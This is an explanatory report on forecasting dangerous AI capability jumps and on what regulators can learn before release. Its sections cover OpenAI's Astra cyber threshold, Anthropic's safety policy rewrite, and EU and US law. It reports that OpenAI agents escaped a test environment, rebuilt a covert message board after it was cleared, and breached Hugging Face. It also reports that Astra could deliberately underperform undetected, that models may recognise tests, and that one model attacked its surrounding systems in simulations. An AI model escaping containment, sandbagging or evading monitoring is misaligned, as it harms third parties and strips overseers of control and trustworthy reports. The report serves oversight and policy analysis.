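If the same proportion held for a large model, researchers would have about nine days' notice of an ability that arrived 60 days into training, but nobody has shown that it holds. Howe, the preprint's only author, trained tiny networks on a single gaming graphics card and studied one ability whose mechanism other researchers had already worked out. Howe recorded the predictions publicly before each test, but in a repository that Howe controls.

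Published models provide a partial check. In three families of open models, the precursor appeared before copying did, but the public checkpoints are too far apart to time this well. After a billion tokens, one model had the precursor but could not copy, and the next checkpoint in the comparison came at 21 billion.

A company would also struggle to measure its false alarms, because it usually trains one large model, not 30, and would need further runs in which the dangerous ability could not form. Without such checks, it could trust a worthless signal. In Howe's experiments on grokking, one indicator seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it raised false alarms on new runs and had mainly been detecting Howe's own changes to the training.

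### The search for other precursors

Identifying precursors of more worrying abilities would probably require developmental interpretability, the study of how mechanisms form inside a network during training. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, compares it to embryology, and most other work on the insides of networks to adult anatomy. Researchers hope to recognise early signs of unsafe behaviour and change the training before the behaviour develops.

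Researchers often use a probe, a small program trained to read some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's internal activity. By applying the same kind of probe to every checkpoint, they can see when the information appears. But the network may never use that information, and a powerful probe may compute the property on its own. Patching gives stronger evidence. Researchers record one component's activity while the network answers correctly, insert it while the network is answering a similar question wrongly, and see whether the answer changes.

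Kendiukhov describes research on how networks learn new facts during further training. A rough, unstable circuit forms first, then its layout stabilizes and it becomes more efficient. A developer might be able to watch for the first stage. But fact recall, like an induction head, is a simple mechanism compared with what a long cyber attack would require. Kendiukhov also lists scaling up and automating these methods among the field's unsolved problems. Howe's artificial language illustrates another difficulty, which is that even when researchers know a necessary part of a mechanism, the network may develop that part for another purpose.

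### Why tests can understate ability

Once a model has an ability, developers can test for it directly, but the result depends on elicitation, the effort they make to bring out the model's best performance. Suppose a model succeeds at a task in 10% of attempts. A tester who lets it try once will usually see it fail, but over 20 independent attempts it has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who can tell when an attempt has worked can let the model try 20 times and use a successful result.

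In its record of changes to its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its early tests lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought the risk of seriously underestimating the model's abilities was low. It also extended the time between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because short deadlines had led testers to rush their attempts to draw out the model's abilities. Frequent tests can catch a new ability sooner, but rushed tests are more likely to miss it.

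Safety training can also lower a score. A model that refuses to write an attack may still be able to write one, so testers who want to measure its ability have to weaken the refusals first. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a test of hacking skill with reduced refusals and without the filters that protect its public products, which improved the measurement but made the experiment more dangerous (OpenAI, 2026).

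Even a thorough test goes out of date, because better post-training or a better harness can later raise the model's score substantially. Anthropic's first safety policy tried to allow for such gains with a buffer, requiring testers to show that a model would stay below a dangerous level even after a sixfold increase in scale. The company dropped the sixfold figure in 2024 because it could not reliably predict how large the buffer needed to be. Forecasts based on fine-tuning small models would not have covered the buffer either, because they have succeeded only for increases smaller than sixfold.

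Better elicitation doesn't reveal a skill that nobody thought to test. The July test measured whether models could find and exploit security flaws. A large group of agents also organised themselves through an improvised message board, an ability the test did not measure. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform without detection when researchers pushed it to.

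### Test points and thresholds

The largest developers have written policies on when they will test a model and which results require action. These policies usually define capability thresholds, which are descriptions of abilities that would call for stronger protection. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from December 2023 and has two main levels, High and Critical. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and rewrote it in February 2026.

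Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024, staff made a preliminary assessment, then a comprehensive one if necessary, and then decided whether the model had reached a threshold. The policy required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) or after six months of post-training improvements. At recent rates of growth, effective compute quadruples in a little over six months, so a typical leading developer would meet both conditions at about the same time.

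The main differences between the old rules and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as rewritten in February, are these:

| | Before the rewrite | After the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Assessment after four times the effective compute or six months of post-training | A Risk Report every three to six months, with updates for much more capable models |
| Models in internal use | Subject to the same assessments | A published discussion within 30 days, if Anthropic decides that the model poses significant additional risks |
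| Thresholds for AI research | A lower one, for a model that can do all the work of an entry-level researcher, and a higher one, for a dramatic acceleration of progress | One, for a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| If protections fall short | A commitment not to train or deploy the model | A commitment to delay only in certain situations, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead |

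Anthropic argued that a company that paused alone would fall behind less careful competitors. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, expected the move away from hard commitments to upset some people.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, identify another problem with the old rules, which gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold because doing so could require very expensive protections or even a pause. The new rules weaken that incentive, but they also make a declaration less consequential. Williams and Freund welcome the reporting on internal models but point out that Anthropic still judges its own progress and decides what to remove from most public reports. For instance, the 30-day limit starts when Anthropic decides that an internal model poses significant additional risks, and employees may already have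 been using the model for some time.

The rewrite also removed a threshold that was becoming hard to assess: whether a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February, two weeks before the removal, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do this, but added that ruling it out with confidence was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like.

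The remaining threshold may be even harder to detect in time. Anthropic clarified in April that the threshold refers to the pace of progress in AI capabilities, not to researchers' productivity. A change of pace shows up only over several models, and METR's later estimate for Anthropic ranged from 1.3 to 3 times the previous pace. Although METR used a more recent baseline than the policy's 2018 to 2024, a range that wide would make it hard to tell when anyone had reached the threshold of twice the earlier pace. The February text says Anthropic might add earlier or more easily measured thresholds, which would give more warning.

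### Four weeks' notice of Astra

OpenAI's framework had its most important test so far in August 2026. A model reaches the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal.

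OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out this level for Astra, which it had not yet released. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and it began monitoring the model's reasoning for dangerous actions during training and testing as well as in use. Acting before it had proof was sensible, because gathering the proof took more than three weeks.

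OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical level on 1 September and gave the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. Some of those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public only between June and August. They were all in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages. Astra did far better on this test than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

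Experts then directed Astra at a well-protected browser and operating system. It built one attack that ran commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a particular file, and another that gave an ordinary user account full control. These results are the most relevant to the threshold because it concerns real, well-protected systems. A perfect score on a benchmark doesn't show how far a model's ability extends beyond its questions.

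OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first announcement, and initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. The public therefore had advance notice of the release but not of the ability, which Astra already had when OpenAI announced the result. OpenAI successfully detected the ability, but this is little evidence about whether such abilities can be forecast. Crossing a threshold also doesn't prove that there was a jump. OpenAI had first treated a model as High in February, and steady progress would also have taken a model past the next threshold eventually.

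### A week's delay in July

Only a month earlier, OpenAI had been much slower to notice what its models were doing. During the July test of hacking skill, its agents escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The main events, some of them from Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), were:

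| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the message board, but they let the test continue |
| 4–6 July | After an outage, OpenAI clears the board and repairs the flaw that the agents had exploited |
| 8 July | The agents have rebuilt the board by another method, and the main attack begins |
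| 11–13 July | The attack reaches its peak |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July | An internal alert at OpenAI reports unusual activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, asking whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, about a week after the attack peaked, OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

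The victim, Hugging Face, was the first to notice the intrusion, through software that used a language model to sort security alerts and picked out a revealing pattern. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) correctly attributed the attack to a system of AI agents, but the company did not yet know whose model was behind it.

OpenAI already had evidence that its models could hack, and was running the test to measure how well. It failed to notice that they were also hacking outside the test. More thorough capability testing would not have solved this, and might have made it worse without better isolation and monitoring. OpenAI has acknowledged that it could have responded faster to some of the early signals.

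The model that contributed most to the intrusion was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. A policy that required checks only before release would not have covered it, which is a strong argument for including internal models in company policies.

OpenAI later used the hardest tasks from the July test to build a new test in which models can attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the work. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of simulated runs, and Astra attempted them in none. This is encouraging evidence against a repeat of the July misbehaviour, but weaker evidence about kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI has not yet seen.

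## What regulators can learn in advance

A regulator sees much less of a model than the company that builds it. Before the model exists, the most useful question is how much compute the company plans to use for training, and several laws now use that number as a starting point.

### Why laws count training compute

Developers can estimate a training run's compute in advance because they choose the network's size and the amount of data before the run begins. At six operations per parameter per token, training a network that uses 100 billion parameters for each token on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU's AI Act asks companies for early notice partly because training takes so much planning, including reserving compute, according to the explanatory passage in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*.

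Compute also broadly tracks ability, because more of it lowers the loss and a lower loss usually improves test results. The AI Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most advanced models of their time and others with an equivalent impact. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the Act presumes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs to this group. California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶. The compute used in the largest training runs has recently grown 4.5-fold a year, and at that rate it takes about 18 months to rise from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations.

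California's law also requires a state department to review the threshold every year from January 2027. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute does well on the first two criteria but less well on the third, because the developer keeps the records.

### What the number misses

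By the same six-operations rule, pretraining the largest DeepSeek-V4 model took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, 3% below the EU's threshold. Whether the model crosses the threshold depends on what other computation counts, such as the training of DeepSeek's specialist models.

Better methods cause a larger problem. If algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, an ability that took 10²⁵ operations in 2024, when the EU adopted the Act, would take about 10²⁴ two years later. Better data can have a similar effect. Post-training can greatly raise scores at fixed pretraining compute, as it did on hard mathematics problems. California and New York count the operations used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but a better method may add a lot of ability with few operations. Neither state counts the computation a model does when it answers users, and a harness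 adds nothing to the total even when it raises a network's score a lot, as OpenAI's harness did for Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

Meanwhile, growing budgets push more models past the compute threshold. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice on safety assumed that the strictest rules would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. In a 2025 statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might exceed 10²⁵ operations within a few years. Raising the threshold would exclude many unremarkable models, but it would also miss more small, efficient ones. The experts therefore suggested that the Commission also consider thresholds based on capabilities.

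A compute threshold would not help with the kind of jump Byrnes expects, because a training run on one gaming graphics card would be far too small to trigger a notice anywhere. The early experiments, which a regulator would most want to hear about, would also be too small.

### Notice to the European Commission

The European Commission's *Article 52*, which includes amendments up to July 2026, requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model passes the compute threshold, or after "it becomes known that it will be met". Suppose a training run will use 5 × 10²⁵ operations, spread evenly over 100 days. It passes the threshold of 10²⁵ on day 20, so a company that counted its two weeks from then would have until day 34 to give notice. But a company that had planned the run would have known the total before day 1. Its two weeks would start when it settled the plan, so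 the Commission could receive the notice before training or shortly after it began.

The notice has to contain enough information to show that the model meets the condition. The company may add arguments that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, which the Commission can reject. The Commission can also classify a model trained with less compute, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientists. But to use this power, it has to know that the model exists and have some idea of what it can do.

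### Forecasts and tests under the code of practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires much more of companies that choose to sign it, which include OpenAI and Anthropic. Signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter requires each signatory to divide every major risk into tiers, defined by what a model can do, with at least one tier that the model has not reached. The company must then estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but it must explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

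These estimates go into the company's safety framework. The company must complete the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. It must also give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, within five business days. If training takes several months, the AI Office could therefore receive the forecast before training ends.

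No reliable method exists for forecasting a dangerous ability that small models completely lack, so these estimates may often be wrong, but they could still be valuable. OpenAI published its GPT-4 forecasts only alongside the results, whereas a company that has given a regulator a dated forecast can't quietly drop it later. After a few years, the AI Office could see which companies predict their own models well.

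Signatories also agree to run quick tests at set points throughout a model's life. They choose the points, which can be based on measures such as time, training compute, stage of development or the number of people with access. These tests can be automatic, and worrying results should lead to a deeper assessment. But the company runs the tests and reads the results, which the AI Office normally sees in the Model Report, a document on the model's abilities and risks that is due by the day of release. If the Office accepts that a company is acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later.

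The Model Report must cover any new architecture that substantially improves efficiency or ability, and any scaling law that suggests a new way to improve models. Both are especially important for predicting capability jumps. If a report described an architecture as important as the transformer, regulators would probably learn of it years before its full effect, since the transformer's advantage grew with scale. If the new architecture helped immediately, the report would come too late to warn them about the first model that used it.

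The code also deals with some of the weaknesses of compute. A company must update its report if more post-training, new tools or more computation per answer materially changes what the model can do. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the update before customers get the new version.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can now request information, demand access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for companies whose models pose systemic risk.

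The Hugging Face break-in raised the more basic question of whether the Act covers models that are still being tested. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Many lawyers therefore doubt that it covers what OpenAI's agents did in July. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but considers the Act applicable once a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market.

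On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions (Diário de Notícias, *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*). It asked how many incidents had happened, which models had caused them and where Europe was affected. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said companies had been reporting incidents but the Commission still had no overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen also thought the companies did not always know what their agents were doing, and a duty to report can't give regulators information that the companies don't have.

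*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission was still gathering information in late November. It also describes an open letter in which campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament object that the most demanding rules rely on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results for itself.

### State laws in the United States

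California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and place most of their duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The table compares the texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
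| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Before a company develops a model in the state | No filing | A statement of who the company is, who owns it and whom to contact |
| Internal use | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | The same, but the state must agree to a different schedule |
| Release | A public report, with a summary of risk assessments, by the day of release | The same |
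| Critical safety incident | A report within 15 days of discovery | A report within 72 hours of establishing the incident or having good reason to believe it happened |

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) dates the final version of New York's law to 27 March 2026 and treats its shorter deadline for reporting incidents as a major difference from California's law.

The summaries on internal use matter most for advance warning, because companies may use a model for months before they release it. Companies send them to California's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. An analysis for the California State Assembly shows that lawmakers removed these assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements. The summaries are also quarterly, so if a company starts using a powerful model the day after it files one, the state may not hear about the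 model for three months.

Both states define a critical safety incident narrowly. In most cases, somebody must have been hurt or the damage must be catastrophic, meaning harm to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in losses. An incident without such harm counts only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The July break-in may not have qualified. The EU's code has a wider category, serious cybersecurity breaches, which a company must report within five days of learning that its model was involved. OpenAI learned this on 20 July, so even under this rule it could have waited until 25 July, four days after it told the public.

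Illinois's SB 315 adds audits from 2028. California and New York require large developers to publish how they use outside assessors, but do not set up a general system of independent audits. An auditor could find that a company broke its own safety rules, even if the company might never report it. An audit of past conduct is less likely to uncover an ability that those rules failed to anticipate.

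### Testing a model directly

The UK AI Security Institute has a simulated 32-step network attack. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, a newer version finished it in 6 of 10. Regulators would have learned from a compute notice only that Mythos Preview was a very large model.

With only ten attempts per version, the improvement between the two is uncertain. Two models that both succeeded 45% of the time would differ by at least three successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. The first completed attack is much stronger evidence, because a model that lacks the skills can't finish 32 steps by luck.

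Testers can also get some warning before the first success by recording how far each attempt goes. Suppose a model is equally likely to fail at every step and its attempt ends at the first failure:

| Success rate per step | Average steps completed | Chance of finishing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 3% |
| 96.3% | 18 | 30% |
| 98.4% | 25 | 60% |

A model in the first row would probably fail all ten attempts, but its partial progress would already be visible. Real attempts are messier than this, and a simulation can't show that a model would get past alert defenders on a real network.

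This kind of test needs a trained model, so it can't influence the decision to train one. Testers also need a version of the model with few refusals and filters, and enough computing time for long attempts. The results are most useful weeks before release, when the company can still add protections. OpenAI needed more than three weeks to confirm that Astra had reached its Critical level, so a government team that got access a few days before release could easily miss a similar ability.

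The experts behind the EU's code point out that the British institute has no regulation to enforce, so it depends on companies to give it access. They admired its staff, saying it had hired leading specialists by recruiting quickly and paying far more than government normally does, and they urged the EU to do the same. In 2025 they complained that nobody at the AI Office was assigned to follow the latest developments. The Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and has begun briefing its advisory bodies on capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research.

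### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, said his company would match the commitment. Embedded evaluators could fill the largest gap in the laws, because they can examine a model while employees are using it, long before a release triggers a report.

METR's researchers could study unreleased models during their stay at Anthropic, which gave an idea of what such access can achieve. But Anthropic withheld key evidence from the published report, so outsiders could not check its warning. A promise of access alone would not let them do so.

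The EU's code offers a reasonable standard for judging the pledges. It counts evaluators as independent only if they have no financial or operational dependence on the company and can reach their own conclusions. Companies must also give outside researchers access after release, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Evaluators can send information about their access and resources directly to the AI Office. An embedded evaluator who could report directly to a regulator would be much more useful than one who reported only to the company. A company can also drop a voluntary pledge whenever it wants, and Anthropic has already weakened its promise to pause if protections fell short.

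Placing evaluators inside the company isn't enough either. OpenAI's staff saw the agents' message board weeks before the attack on Hugging Face and let the test continue. An evaluator would have needed to recognise the danger and have the authority to stop the test, or at least a way to alert someone who could.

### When each warning arrives

How often regulators need new information depends on whether AI progress slows, holds steady or accelerates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes all three as plausible up to 2030. The EU's code requires updated reports on the most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every seven months, it grows about 1.8-fold between two reports. If the doubling time halves, the growth is 3.3-fold. A schedule that suits the first case could leave a regulator badly out of date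 in the second, so rules that require an update whenever a model's abilities change are safer than a fixed calendar.

Astra shows how much still depends on companies' choices. OpenAI announced its concerns about the model almost four weeks before release, although the main reports required in the EU and California are due only by release. The laws and voluntary arrangements together give regulators the following warnings:

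| Stage | What a regulator may learn | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | In the EU, that a model will exceed 10²⁵ operations, and when a signatory of the code expects to reach its next risk tier. In New York from 2027, which large companies are developing models | A compute notice doesn't identify abilities, and the forecasts may be wrong or arrive after training has begun |
| Before internal use | Results from embedded evaluators or government testers, if the company invites them and lets them share what they find | None of these laws guarantees a regulator test results at this stage |
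| During internal use | In California, and in New York from 2027, summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk | Up to three months may pass between summaries |
| Before release | The EU's Model Report, the public reports in California and New York, and any voluntary tests by the UK institute | The required reports can arrive on the day of release, and the full EU report sometimes later |
| Only afterwards | Incidents, abilities that users or new harnesses bring out, and from 2028 the results of audits in Illinois | The harm may already have happened, and the company may not know that its model caused it |
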